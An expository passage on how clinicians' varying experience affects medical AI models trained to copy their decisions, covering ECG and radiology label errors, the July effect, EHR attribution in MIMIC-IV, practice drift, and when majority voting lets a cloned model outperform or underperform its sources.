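Suppose a model learns to predict whether a radiologist would call an image abnormal. If the radiologists are accurate but have a low threshold, the model will flag too many images. But it will still rank the images correctly from least to most suspicious, so developers can raise the cut-off for flagging an image. To choose the new cut-off, they need some images with a reference standard, such as a biopsy result. One cut-off won't be enough if the radiologists used different thresholds for different patients, for example by recalling women with a family history of breast cancer more readily.

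Inaccurate labels are harder to repair. If the errors are random, the model needs more data and becomes less certain than it should be. An obvious cancer that one reader in five overlooks gets a probability of 0.8 instead of nearly 1, but it still ranks above a healthy breast that few readers flag. Systematic errors make the ranking wrong, because a cancer that most readers mistake for normal tissue is ranked among the healthy images, where no cut-off can separate it from them.

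Novices can also improve while labelling a training set, so their first labels may be worse than their last. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, mammogram readers who were new to breast MRI improved during the reading task, even though nobody told them which answers were right. Readers who already had MRI experience did not improve.

### Electrocardiograms

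Doctors learn to recognise dangerous patterns in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. GE HealthCare's *How Can We Fix the ECG Training Gap for Medical Students* describes a study of first-year residents in internal medicine, who interpreted common ECGs correctly only half the time. Only 10% missed a heart attack, but 40% missed ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, and 87% missed complete heart block, in which signals from the heart's upper chambers no longer reach the lower ones.

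A model trained to copy these residents would usually recognise a heart attack, because nine in ten residents did. For complete heart block, it would give the correct diagnosis a probability of only about 13%. Training it on the majority's label would not help, because most residents missed that diagnosis.

The broadest evidence on ECG reading comes from *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations*, a 2020 meta-analysis. It combined 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Before any training provided by the studies, medical students were right 42.0% of the time, residents 55.8%, practising physicians 68.5% and cardiologists 74.9%. The cardiologist group included fellows still training in the specialty.

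These four numbers come from different people who took different tests, so they can't be read as a learning curve. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* notes that researchers wrote most of the tests for their own studies, with about ten questions each and no standard set of ECGs. If they gave cardiologists harder traces than they gave students, the true gap is wider than it looks. An expert panel usually decided the correct answers, which may favour doctors who trained in the same way as the panel. People who are good at reading ECGs may also be more likely to choose cardiology, in which case some of the difference existed before they had any experience.

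Comparisons on a single test avoid the first of these problems. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research*, from December 2025, includes a study in which first-year residents scored 73.3%, second-years 77.8%, third-years 84.4% and experts 93.3%. The steady rise makes it more likely that residents improve, although the study compared different people rather than following one group over time. Scores also depend heavily on the test. First-year residents in this study did better than practising physicians in the meta-analysis.

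### When new trainees arrive

Each July at American teaching hospitals, graduating residents leave, new interns arrive, and the other trainees move up a year, so much of the work passes to people with less experience of it. If this inexperience harmed patients, we would expect more deaths in July than in May. Doctors call such a rise in deaths the July effect.

*July effect* (2011), an early review of the research, found some evidence that patients fare worse early in the academic year, when new trainees start. *Reassessing the July Effect*, a much larger and later review by Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues, found almost none. Of the 113 studies they collected, 92 reported no effect. When they combined the results on mortality, the odds of death were 1.01 times as high early in the academic year as later (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05). They rated the quality of about half of the studies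 as fair or poor, but leaving those out barely changed the estimate.

Some illnesses are more common or more severe at certain times of year, so the better studies also look at hospitals without trainees. In Zogg and colleagues' analysis of readmissions, patients with pneumonia were more likely to return to a teaching hospital within 30 days if they had been admitted in July or August. But the rise was slightly larger at non-teaching hospitals, so new trainees don't explain it.

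Recent studies mostly find no July effect on deaths. *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* (Celdir, Wehby and colleagues, 2025) compared 78,371 admissions to teaching hospitals with 23,518 to non-teaching hospitals and found no effect on deaths among patients with cirrhosis. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* (Adenusi, Asifat and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in deaths from bleeding in the upper gut, or in how many patients had an endoscopy. However, that study didn't include non-teaching hospitals for comparison, and its confidence interval includes odds of death up to 40% higher in July and August.

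In England, new doctors start on the first Wednesday in August. An earlier study found that emergency patients admitted that day had 6% higher odds of death than those admitted on the last Wednesday in July. In 2012, the health service began requiring new doctors to spend at least four days shadowing the person they were replacing. Balinskaite, Bottle and Aylin (2021), in *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality*, studied 644,018 admissions on these Wednesdays from 2003 to 2019. The odds of death were 3% higher on changeover day before the programme and 6% higher after it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers could not rule out a small effect because they had only two days of admissions a year.

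The sickest patients may be an exception. The Boston Globe describes a 2013 study by Harvard researcher Anupam Jena and colleagues that looked at heart attack patients who already had a high risk of dying. Their mortality at teaching hospitals was about 3.6 percentage points higher in July than in May, with no such change at non-teaching hospitals.

Zogg and colleagues suggest that in July senior staff watch new trainees more closely, nurses help coordinate care, and trainees are more cautious. If so, July mortality reflects how well the whole team copes and is a poor measure of the quality of a new intern's first decisions. Four of the studies they reviewed did find more medication errors, near misses or other undesirable events early in the training year.

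Doctors' decisions can change with experience even when death rates don't, and behavioural cloning copies those decisions. *Impact of Trainee Involvement on Outcomes in Acute Cholangitis* compared patients with an infection of the bile ducts in the first quarter of the academic year (July to September) and the last. Mortality was similar, but doctors sent more patients to intensive care and put more on breathing tubes in the first quarter. The paper attributes this to new trainees, who may intervene early or unnecessarily. A model trained on first-quarter records would learn to intervene more often, and a developer who checked only death rates would not notice the difference.

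Celdir and colleagues also estimated that the July changeover made hospital stays 19% longer for cirrhosis patients with severe complications. That estimate is doubtful, because their separate results show stays 1% longer in July than in May at teaching hospitals and 7% shorter elsewhere, which implies a relative increase of about 9%. Most of that increase comes from the shorter stays at hospitals without trainees.

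### Older doctors

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) looks beyond new trainees to experienced doctors. It covers 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over, treated by 18,854 hospitalists. Hospitalists treat only patients staying in hospital and work scheduled shifts, so which doctor a patient gets depends mostly on the day of admission. Patients' recorded characteristics were similar whatever the doctor's age. The researchers also adjusted for case mix and compared doctors within the same hospital.

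Among patients whose doctor was under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days of admission. The figure was 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is about one extra death for every 77 patients. Age is an imperfect measure of experience, but Tsugawa and colleagues found similar results when they used years since residency instead. They preferred age because the residency date was missing for 35.5% of doctors.

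Age made no detectable difference, however, among doctors with more than about 200 admissions a year, while among those with fewer than 90, each extra ten years of age was associated with 19% higher odds of a patient dying. Frequent practice may keep a doctor's knowledge current, or doctors whose abilities are declining may cut back their hours. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether doctors get worse as they age, because a doctor who was 65 in 2012 had trained in a different era from one who was 35.

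Outdated practice is plausibly part of the explanation. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?*, an article from August 2025, cites a systematic review which found that older doctors had less factual knowledge and were less likely to follow appropriate standards of care. Doctors who trained at the same time may share outdated habits, which would appear in the records as systematic errors.

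Doctors therefore do not necessarily improve steadily with years in practice. A radiologist without a fellowship may improve quickly for three years and slowly for the next 17, while a hospitalist who sees few patients may have worse results at 60 than a colleague of 35. A developer who assumed that the longest-serving doctors made the best decisions would be roughly right about these radiologists but wrong about these hospitalists.

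## Can records show who decided and how experienced they were?

Hospital records usually show who entered an order, but often not whose decision it was. MIMIC-IV, a widely used public dataset of hospital records, doesn't record whether a clinician was an intern or an attending. A hospital can fill some of these gaps from its own staff files. Even then, it is hard to give novices' decisions the right weight, because trainees and attendings treat different patients and medicine changes while doctors learn.

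### Who made the decision

In intensive care, the person who enters an order may be carrying out a group's decision. For *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions*, researchers spent 35 hours watching teams that each had one attending, one fellow and several residents. The teams discussed patients' breathing support together on morning rounds and entered the orders afterwards. If a resident enters ventilator settings that the attending chose, the record shows the resident's name, and a developer who gave that resident's orders less weight would also be giving less weight to the attending's decision.

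The attending may have had no part in a decision made at night. *Developing Resident-Sensitive Quality Measures for Internal Medicine* describes five Toronto hospitals where a senior resident leads the medical teams overnight and discusses most decisions with an attending only the next morning. The researchers so credited that resident with admissions and certain orders between 6 pm and 8 am. The rule is simple and fits how those hospitals work, but it also credits the senior resident with anything a junior colleague decided alone.

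Other researchers have tried to identify who was looking after a patient from the notes, orders and mouse clicks that clinicians leave in the record. In *A Feasibility Study to Attribute Patients to Primary Interns on Inpatient Ward Teams* (2019), Schumacher, Wu and colleagues asked five attendings in Cincinnati to write down each day which intern was mainly responsible for each patient. Their best model found 79% of the true intern-patient pairings and correctly rejected 98% of the false ones. However, only 116 of the 1,511 records they examined were true pairings. If the same rates held across all of them, the model would pick out about 92 true pairings and 33 false ones, so roughly a quarter of its matches would be wrong.

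*Using electronic health records to identify the daily primary provider during hospitalization* (Ingraham, Shyu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that identifies the clinician responsible for a patient on a given day. It matched a physician's chart review on 93% of 3,626 patient-days. But the responsible clinician did not necessarily make each decision that day.

How well records identify the right resident also depends on the setting. At a children's hospital in Philadelphia, a model matched residents to their clinic and emergency patients almost perfectly. On the wards, at one cut-off, it found only 56% of the patients residents said they had had a meaningful experience with. Ward residents cover for each other, and one may enter orders for a colleague's patient while the colleague presents the case on rounds. Supervising residents are even harder to trace because they may not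 need to write anything. In San Francisco, a model that picked the most active resident in each patient's chart identified the right supervisor on children's wards 72% of the time. Picking the resident who was active across most of the team's patients raised this to 85%, but the same approach reached only 69% in orthopaedic surgery.

Even the field that names the attending can be wrong. *Factors Associated With Inpatient Subspecialty Consultation Patterns Among Pediatric Hospitalists* found that this field did not match the signatures on attendings' notes for 4% of patient-days. In *Attributing Patient-Level Metrics to Rotating Providers*, Herzke and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of no gold standard for dividing a patient's results among several doctors.

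The choice of rule also changes how much experience a trainee appears to have. *Resident Exposure to Acutely Ill Patients Over the Course of Residency* credits a drug to the resident who ordered it, a procedure to the one who performed it, and most other care to the first to sign the main emergency note, so two residents can count the same patient. *Substantial Variation Exists in Clinical Exposure to Chief Complaints Among Residents* credits each patient only to the first resident assigned, who usually does most of the thinking about the initial diagnosis and treatment.

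### What the identifiers contain

The MIMIC-IV records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* explains that algorithms remove protected health information before researchers receive the data. Clinicians appear as random codes such as "P003AB". According to MIMIC's *provider* page, separate columns give the codes of the people who admitted the patient, entered information and ordered care. These codes help show who did what, but the provider table only lists them, with no job title, specialty, training year or start date. MIMIC's *caregiver* page describes a second set of codes for intensive care staff, also without these details. Because the two sets are separate, a developer can't readily follow one doctor from the ward to the intensive care unit.

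Counting the earlier orders under each clinician's code would not reliably measure experience, because the count leaves out orders placed before the dataset begins. An attending with 20 years in practice would start at zero, like an intern. MIMIC-IV also shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount to protect privacy. This keeps each patient's events in sequence but hides the sequence in which a doctor saw different patients, which a developer would need to plot a learning curve.

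Other datasets have similar gaps. Many hospitals convert their records to a shared format called OMOP so that researchers can pool them. HL7's *StructureDefinition Provider*, which specifies how OMOP describes clinicians, lists specialty, place of work, gender and year of birth, but not stage of training or number of cases. Year of birth would separate most interns from most senior attendings, but would do little to distinguish two doctors of 40 who have done very different amounts of work. Emory OMOP's *Provider* page notes that the original hospital system distinguishes attending, ordering, performing and authoring clinicians, and that de-identified datasets often hide their names.

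Hospitals themselves can usually find out more about who made a decision and how experienced they were. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2019) matched logs from Stanford's record system to residents' rotation schedules. *Frequency, Timing, and Types of Medication Ordering Errors Made by Residents* linked 1,772,462 drug orders to the training year of the 335 residents who placed them. Pharmacists intervened on 3.9% of the orders. In every training year, the most common problem was failing to monitor or adjust a dose for the patient's kidney function, so down-weighting the interns would leave many examples of the same mistake in the data. Errors were slightly less common at night, although pharmacists may catch fewer of them then.

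### Different patients for trainees and attendings

Suppose a hospital can identify who made each decision and compares death rates for attendings and trainees. Attendings lose 2% of their mildly ill patients and 20% of their severely ill ones, while trainees lose 3% and 24%. The trainees do worse with both kinds of patient. But if half of the attendings' patients are severely ill and a tenth of the trainees' are, the overall death rates are 11% for attendings and 5.1% for trainees, which makes the trainees look safer.

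Hospitals differ in which patients they give to trainees. *Resident and hospitalist perspectives on the "great teaching case"* (2014) studied 1,426 admissions to a Mayo Clinic hospital in Arizona, where a senior doctor sent each patient to a teaching service with residents or to one without. The hospital encouraged these senior doctors to choose educational cases for the residents, and in surveys the doctors favoured rare and complex cases. Residents believed they received more than their share of older patients, cancer patients, people with chronic pain and transfers from other hospitals.

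The records mostly didn't support this. Of the characteristics the researchers measured, only age clearly differed, and the residents' patients were younger (66.7 years on average, compared with 69.3). Scores for other serious illnesses were almost the same. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone comparing the two services, but the researchers had no reliable way to measure how difficult a patient was or how long an admission would take, and a doctor might consider both when deciding who should go to the residents. Some patients also went to the other service only because the residents could not take more patients.

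The paper also cites a 2009 study of two hospitals where the split was much less even. Sicker patients went to the teaching services, reportedly because the staff who ran the other services were less comfortable treating them. In the robotic prostatectomy data, by contrast, the most experienced surgeons had the harder cases. A correction for case mix that works in one hospital could therefore shift the estimates in the wrong direction in another.

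Comparing whole services avoids having to work out who decided on each order. *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) trained separate models on the two kinds of service. The models' recommendations varied somewhat, but their top suggestions were similar and agreed with clinical guidelines. This suggests that including records from teaching services does little harm to a model that learns common orders. It doesn't show that trainees decide as well as attendings, because teaching teams include an attending. The top suggestions are also probably routine orders, on which doctors differ least.

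### Learning doctors and changing medicine

Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, tested how quickly old records become less useful. They trained models on Stanford's hospital orders from different years, then used each model to predict what doctors would order for patients admitted in 2013. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that, given one order the doctor placed and one the doctor did not, the model ranks the placed order higher. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

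| Training data | Patients | AUC | Share of top ten suggestions that doctors ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10,727 | 0.888 | 29.8% |
| 2012 | 12,503 | 0.922 | 36.8% |
| 2009–2012 | 34,812 | 0.919 | 35.4% |

*Accuracy in predicting hospital orders in 2013*

Adding three older years to the 2012 data nearly tripled the number of patients and made the predictions slightly worse. A further analysis of Stanford's data found that a single month from 2012 predicted the 2013 orders better than all twelve months of 2009, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.88. The older years helped only when the researchers reduced the weight of each record as it aged. The best results came from halving the weight about every four months:

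$$w = 2^{-m/4}$$

where $m$ is the record's age in months. A record from a year ago counts for an eighth as much as one from today, and a record from three years ago for about a five-hundredth.

The four-month figure is an average over very different decisions. Chen and colleagues compared the orders most associated with each diagnosis in 2009 and 2012, scoring their similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). Chemotherapy admissions scored 0.67, because the drugs and the treatments for their side effects had hardly changed. Pneumonia scored 0.35, largely because the 2009 swine flu pandemic had led doctors to order many flu tests and antiviral drugs. Some changes had nothing to do with medical judgement, such as when the hospital replaced one kind of virus test with another. Newer habits are also not always better. For joint pain, the 2009 list featured tests for arthritis, while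 the 2012 list featured intravenous opioids and the laxatives that patients on opioids need.

Developers can easily miss this loss of relevance. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) point out that researchers usually test medical models on patients drawn at random from the whole study period. A model that has learned how clinicians practised in 2009 can then raise its score by predicting other decisions from 2009.

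Changes in medicine are also hard to separate from changes in a doctor's skill, because a doctor's case count rises as the calendar advances. Write the quality of a decision as

$$q = a_i + b\,n + c\,t$$

where $a_i$ is doctor $i$'s starting level, $n$ is the number of earlier cases, $t$ is the year, $b$ is the gain from each case and $c$ is the yearly gain from better medicine. If every doctor sees 200 patients a year, $n = 200(t - t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the year the doctor started. Then

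$$q = (a_i - 200\,b\,t_i) + (200\,b + c)\,t$$

Developers can estimate only the sum $200b + c$ from the records. If decisions improve by two points a year, the cause could be practice, better drugs or any mixture of the two. Adding doctors to the data doesn't help if they all see patients at the same rate and may have started at different skill levels. Developers can begin to separate these causes if some doctors see patients faster than others, if they assume that each year's newcomers start equally skilled, or if improvement is steep at first and then levels off.

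These two kinds of change call for different weights. The weights usually agree within one doctor's career, because the doctor's latest records are also those made with the most experience, but they often conflict across a hospital. At Stanford, about a third of the clinicians who authorised orders in one year did not appear in the next. Graduating residents leave just when they have the most experience, and their records only get older after that. If a record's weight halves every four months and the flow of patients is steady, half of the total weight at the end of October falls on records made since the start of July, when the newest trainees arrived.

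Suppose a developer gives an attending's records three times the weight of a new intern's. If the attending left a year ago, the recency weight reduces that 3 to 0.375, while an intern's order from today keeps a weight of 1, so the intern counts nearly three times as much as the attending. That may be right if a new drug has just replaced the one the attending used. It is probably wrong for recognising complete heart block on an ECG, which looks the same as it did a year ago. Weighting by years in practice can have the opposite problem, favouring doctors whose habits are out of date. A single half-life for all decisions is therefore a poor choice. Developers could use a long half-life for stable decisions and a short one for those that are changing. Some methods in the next sections estimate skill without using experience.

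### Doctors' suspicions in the data

A clinician's judgement can enter a model even when the model is not meant to copy anyone. Many clinical models predict an outcome, such as death or a heart attack, using the tests that doctors ordered. *Who is Tested for Heart Attack and Who Should Be* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) observes that a doctor who decides whether to test for a heart attack is already judging the patient's risk.

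In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) measured how much such clues reveal. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using basic patient information and first-day charges, which show what clinicians ordered and did but not what the tests found. With about 120 pieces of information per patient, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89. This was close to the AUC of published models that used the full record, with 217,000 pieces of information per patient.

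MIMIC-IV shows a similar pattern. A model predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.905 when its only input was which tests doctors had ordered, compared with 0.932 for one that used the laboratory results and vital signs. Using both raised the AUC only to 0.934.

*Behind the paper*, a companion article by the charges study's team, gives the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors order a troponin test when they already suspect a heart attack, so a model can predict heart attacks well from the order without giving the doctor any new information. The team also found that their hospital-wide model did much worse among patients diagnosed with a heart attack. They suggest that it had relied on doctors' suspicions, which no longer distinguished these patients from one another. That is plausible, but ranking patients is harder for any model when all of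 them are seriously ill. Some charges also show illness directly, such as a ventilator charge for a patient who can't breathe well alone.

A test order may mean something different if the doctor is inexperienced. Suppose 5% of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. A skilled doctor orders troponin for 90% of the patients having a heart attack and 10% of the others, while a new trainee orders it for 60% and 30%.

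| | Skilled doctor | New trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of heart attack if tested | 32% | 10% |
| Risk of heart attack if not tested | 0.6% | 2.9% |

*Heart attack risk implied by the decision to test, in an invented example*

A model trained on the skilled doctor's patients would treat a missing test as strong evidence of low risk. For the trainee's untested patients, who include those whose heart attacks the trainee did not suspect, the true risk is five times what the model predicts. For the trainee's tested patients, the model would overstate the risk threefold. If the records didn't show which doctor decided whether to test, a model trained on both doctors' patients would predict average risks that are wrong for each doctor's patients.

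It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Trainees often run the wards at night, but in MIMIC-IV, test orders predicted death about as well for patients admitted at night (an AUC of 0.916) as for those admitted by day (0.901). This is weak evidence that trainees' orders are just as informative, because day staff presumably ordered many of the later tests for patients admitted at night. In the bile duct study, however, doctors used intensive care more readily early in the academic year. A model that had learned from spring records to associate a transfer to intensive care with grave illness would therefore overestimate the danger to patients transferred in July.

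## Does a model that copies trainees make their mistakes?

A developer who can't tell trainees' records from attendings' has to train on all of them together. The model may then be worse than the attendings, about as good, or in some cases better than any of the doctors it copied. The result depends mostly on whether the doctors make the same mistakes and on how the model turns its predictions into a recommendation.

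With enough data, behavioural cloning produces the average of the clinicians' policies, weighted by how many records each clinician supplied:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that clinician $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $w_i(s)$ is the share of the records for that situation that come from clinician $i$. A doctor who treats half of a hospital's stroke patients has half the influence over what the model learns about strokes, regardless of how well those patients do.

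### Two conditions with two treatments

Suppose a common condition has two possible treatments, only one of which is right. Experienced doctors supply 60% of the records and choose correctly 90% of the time. Trainees supply the other 40% and choose correctly 55% of the time. The model's probability of giving the right treatment is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.76$$

A recommender normally shows the most likely action. For every patient with this condition, the right treatment is the most likely one, so the model always recommends it, even though the doctors it learned from were wrong in about a quarter of cases. A model that instead picked treatments at random, in the proportions the doctors chose them, would do better than the trainees and worse than the experienced doctors.

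Now take a condition that the hospital sees mostly at night. Trainees supply 85% of the records and are right only 40% of the time, while the experienced doctors are still right 90% of the time:

$$0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.4 = 0.475$$

The wrong treatment is now slightly more likely than the right one, so a model that always picks the most likely action is wrong for every patient, while the trainees treated 40% correctly. The example deliberately overstates the errors of night staff. In the drug-order data described earlier, residents made slightly fewer errors at night.

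The change from always right to always wrong is abrupt. If experienced doctors are right with probability $q_e$ and trainees with probability $q_t$, and $q_t$ is below one half, the wrong treatment takes over once the trainees' share of the records exceeds

$$w^* = \frac{q_e - 0.5}{q_e - q_t}$$

For the night-time condition, the limit on the trainees' share of the records is 80%. If the trainees had supplied 79% of the records instead of 85%, the model would have recommended the right treatment every time. A new staff rota or giving the experienced doctors' records more weight in training could make that difference. The common condition has no such limit, because trainees are right 55% of the time, so the most likely action would be correct even if they supplied every record.

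Developers can also choose something in between copying the split and always taking the likeliest action. Many generative models have a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which changes the learned probabilities $p(a)$ before the model picks an action:

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls towards zero, the most likely action gets a larger share of the probability.

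| Temperature | Common condition | Night-time condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 45% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

*Probability that the model gives the right treatment*

Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model choose whatever the majority did more often. If the hospital saw equal numbers of both conditions, the model would be right for 62% of patients at a temperature of 1 and for only 50% at a temperature close to zero.

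Extra information can make the problem worse for some patients. Suppose trainees make all the night-time decisions, experienced doctors make all the daytime ones, and the model receives the hour of admission as an input. The model will then learn to copy the trainees at night and the experienced doctors during the day. If the trainees tend to make a mistake that the experienced doctors avoid, a patient admitted at midnight would get the wrong recommendation, while an identical patient admitted at noon would get the right one. A developer might include the hour without realizing that it separates the two groups of doctors.

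### When mistakes cancel

A model that picks the most likely action is right whenever the right action is more common in the records than any single wrong one. Random errors usually leave the right action most common, but systematic errors can make a wrong action more common. With about 100 records of the night-time condition, the right treatment would still be in the majority by chance about 30% of the time. With about 1,000 records this would happen 6% of the time, and with 10,000 practically never.

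When there are more than two options, the model can recommend the right one even if much less than half of the records show it. The sepsis data has 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Suppose doctors chose the best combination only 20% of the time and spread their other choices evenly. Each wrong combination would then appear in about 3% of records, so the model would still recommend the best one. But if a quarter of the records showed the same wrong combination, perhaps because a popular handbook recommended it, the model would recommend that one instead.

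An error that one doctor makes consistently can therefore still cancel out across the hospital. If ten trainees each have a different bad habit, the correct choices of the other nine will usually outweigh each trainee's mistake. The clone would learn the same behavior from ten trainees who each made each of those mistakes one time in ten, because the average is the same.

The rule also assumes that patients who look alike in the records need the same treatment. Suppose 80% of such patients need drug A and 20% need drug B, and the only sign that distinguishes them is mottled skin, which nobody records. Doctors can see the skin and choose correctly 90% of the time. They therefore give drug A to 74% of these patients, so the model always recommends A. It is right for 80% of patients, compared with the doctors' 90%, and wrong for every patient who needs B. The model does worse because the majority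 vote discards a distinction the doctors usually made correctly, not because the doctors were inexperienced.

### Models that outperform the people they copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that plain copying can't make a model better than every person it learned from if each person is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation. This is because the model's average result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best person's. To do better, the model has to use a low temperature, which makes it favor its most likely answer, much like taking a vote. This can work even with one person's records. If a doctor usually knows the right treatment but slips at random, the most likely action is the one the doctor would take without slipping.

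The researchers tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained three models on games from a public collection of about a billion, played by people on the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and the third from those up to 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program.

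At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the best players it was trained on. The model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that the vote removes many of these blunders because different players blunder in different ways.

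The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because these games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They did find less variety in the higher-rated group's moves, but they could measure it only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The models themselves may also have been the limit, since none of the three got clearly past 1500, and they were small and weren't given the board position.

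If their explanation is right, and if medicine resembles chess here, a model that copies trainees would avoid the slips that vary from novice to novice but repeat the mistakes that competent doctors share. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. A model trained this way won't recommend a treatment that no doctor in the records gave.

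A smaller experiment in the same paper looks more like medical labelling. Five simulated experts sorted examples into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best of the five when the experts' rules differed enough and the temperature was low. Each expert made consistent mistakes, like a radiologist with fixed quirks, but the mistakes cancelled out because they differed from expert to expert.

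### Who sees which patients

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to people who share misconceptions. They first repeated the voting result with an encyclopaedia of fictional people and places. Each simulated expert had some facts right and others wrong, and the errors were chosen independently for each expert. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, a model trained on what they wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

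They then pointed out that people who don't know a subject often hold the same false beliefs about it, so a vote may fail. A model can still outperform each of its sources if people mostly supply records on the subjects they know best. For two doctors, $a$ and $b$, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_a(s) - r_b(s))\,(g_a(s) - g_b(s))\big] > 0$$

where $r(s)$ is the quality of a doctor's decisions in situation $s$, $g(s)$ is the share of that situation's records that the doctor supplied, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ means the average over situations. The proof is short. In each situation, copying improves on doctor $a$ by $g_b(r_b - r_a)$ and on doctor $b$ by $g_a(r_a - r_b)$. Both must be positive on average, and adding them gives the formula.

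Suppose a heart specialist makes the right decision for 95% of heart patients and 60% of kidney patients, and the reverse is true of a kidney specialist. Over an equal mix of patients, each is right 77.5% of the time. If each supplies 90% of the records in their own specialty, a model that copies their records is right 91.5% of the time, even without lowering the temperature. If each supplied 90% of the records in the other's specialty, the model would be right only 63.5% of the time.

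Hospitals often meet this requirement by day, since they refer difficult patients to specialists. The night-time condition violates it, because the doctors who are worse at treating it supply most of the records. The product inside the brackets is −0.35 for the night-time condition and +0.07 for the common one. Even when the product is positive, the copied policy can do worse than experienced doctors. In the common condition, it is right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the experienced doctors.

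To test this idea, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and had each simulated expert know only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. But even when the experts were least selective, they were five times as likely to write down a fact they were sure to know as one they were sure to get wrong. A resident on call treats whoever arrives, so hospital records may be much less limited to what the clinicians know.

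Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine facts that no single expert had together. A medical equivalent would be noticing that a cancer drug interacts with a heart drug when the oncologists know about one and the cardiologists know about the other. The model answered 34% of the experiment's questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts tend to occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. The facts were much simpler than those about a patient with two diseases, so the result shows only that combining knowledge in this way is possible.

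### Mistakes that doctors have in common

Chess results can't show whether doctors' mistakes coincide. One economist measured how much individual trainees raised or lowered the cost of their patients' care. Among interns at the end of their first year, a difference of one standard deviation corresponded to a cost difference of about 20%. Among trainees just beginning their second year, who now led a new intern, it was about 70%. Each trainee's habits also became more persistent over time, and overall they converged little. Trainees with such different habits are good candidates for a vote, although a difference in spending is not necessarily a mistake.

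Other evidence points to mistakes that many doctors share. In the drug-order study described earlier, *Frequency, Timing, and Types of Medication Ordering Errors Made by Residents*, kidney-dosing problems shared by residents in every year of training made up about 40% of the errors. They accounted for only about 1.5% of all orders, but most orders don't need kidney adjustment. Whether a clone would repeat the mistake depends on how often residents got the dose wrong for patients whose kidneys were failing. If it was less than half the time, the vote would usually favour the correct dose.

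The residents who missed complete heart block on an ECG 87% of the time are a clearer example. If attendings recognise it 90% of the time, then by the formula for $w^*$ the model would miss it in every patient once residents supplied more than about 52% of the labels. The model's average accuracy could still look good if it did well on other diagnoses.

Experience doesn't protect against a mistake that senior doctors also make. The economist Abaluck and co-authors studied blood transfusion decisions for 1.6 million patients with anaemia in American veterans' hospitals between 2000 and 2015. Apart from the level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, most of the patient characteristics they examined had little effect on who received a transfusion, even though the benefit differed a good deal between patients with different characteristics. The researchers used the partly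 random assignment of patients to doctors to separate real differences in benefit from differences in which patients doctors chose to transfuse.

In simulations, giving the same number of transfusions to better-chosen patients would have reduced deaths within 30 days by 1.1 percentage points, from 9%. That gain is large, though it comes from a simulation rather than a trial. A model trained to copy the decisions in these records would learn to base transfusions almost entirely on haemoglobin. Lowering its sampling temperature would make it follow that rule more strictly but would not improve the rule. Removing the trainees' records would help only if the attendings had been choosing patients differently.

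### Two tests at Stanford

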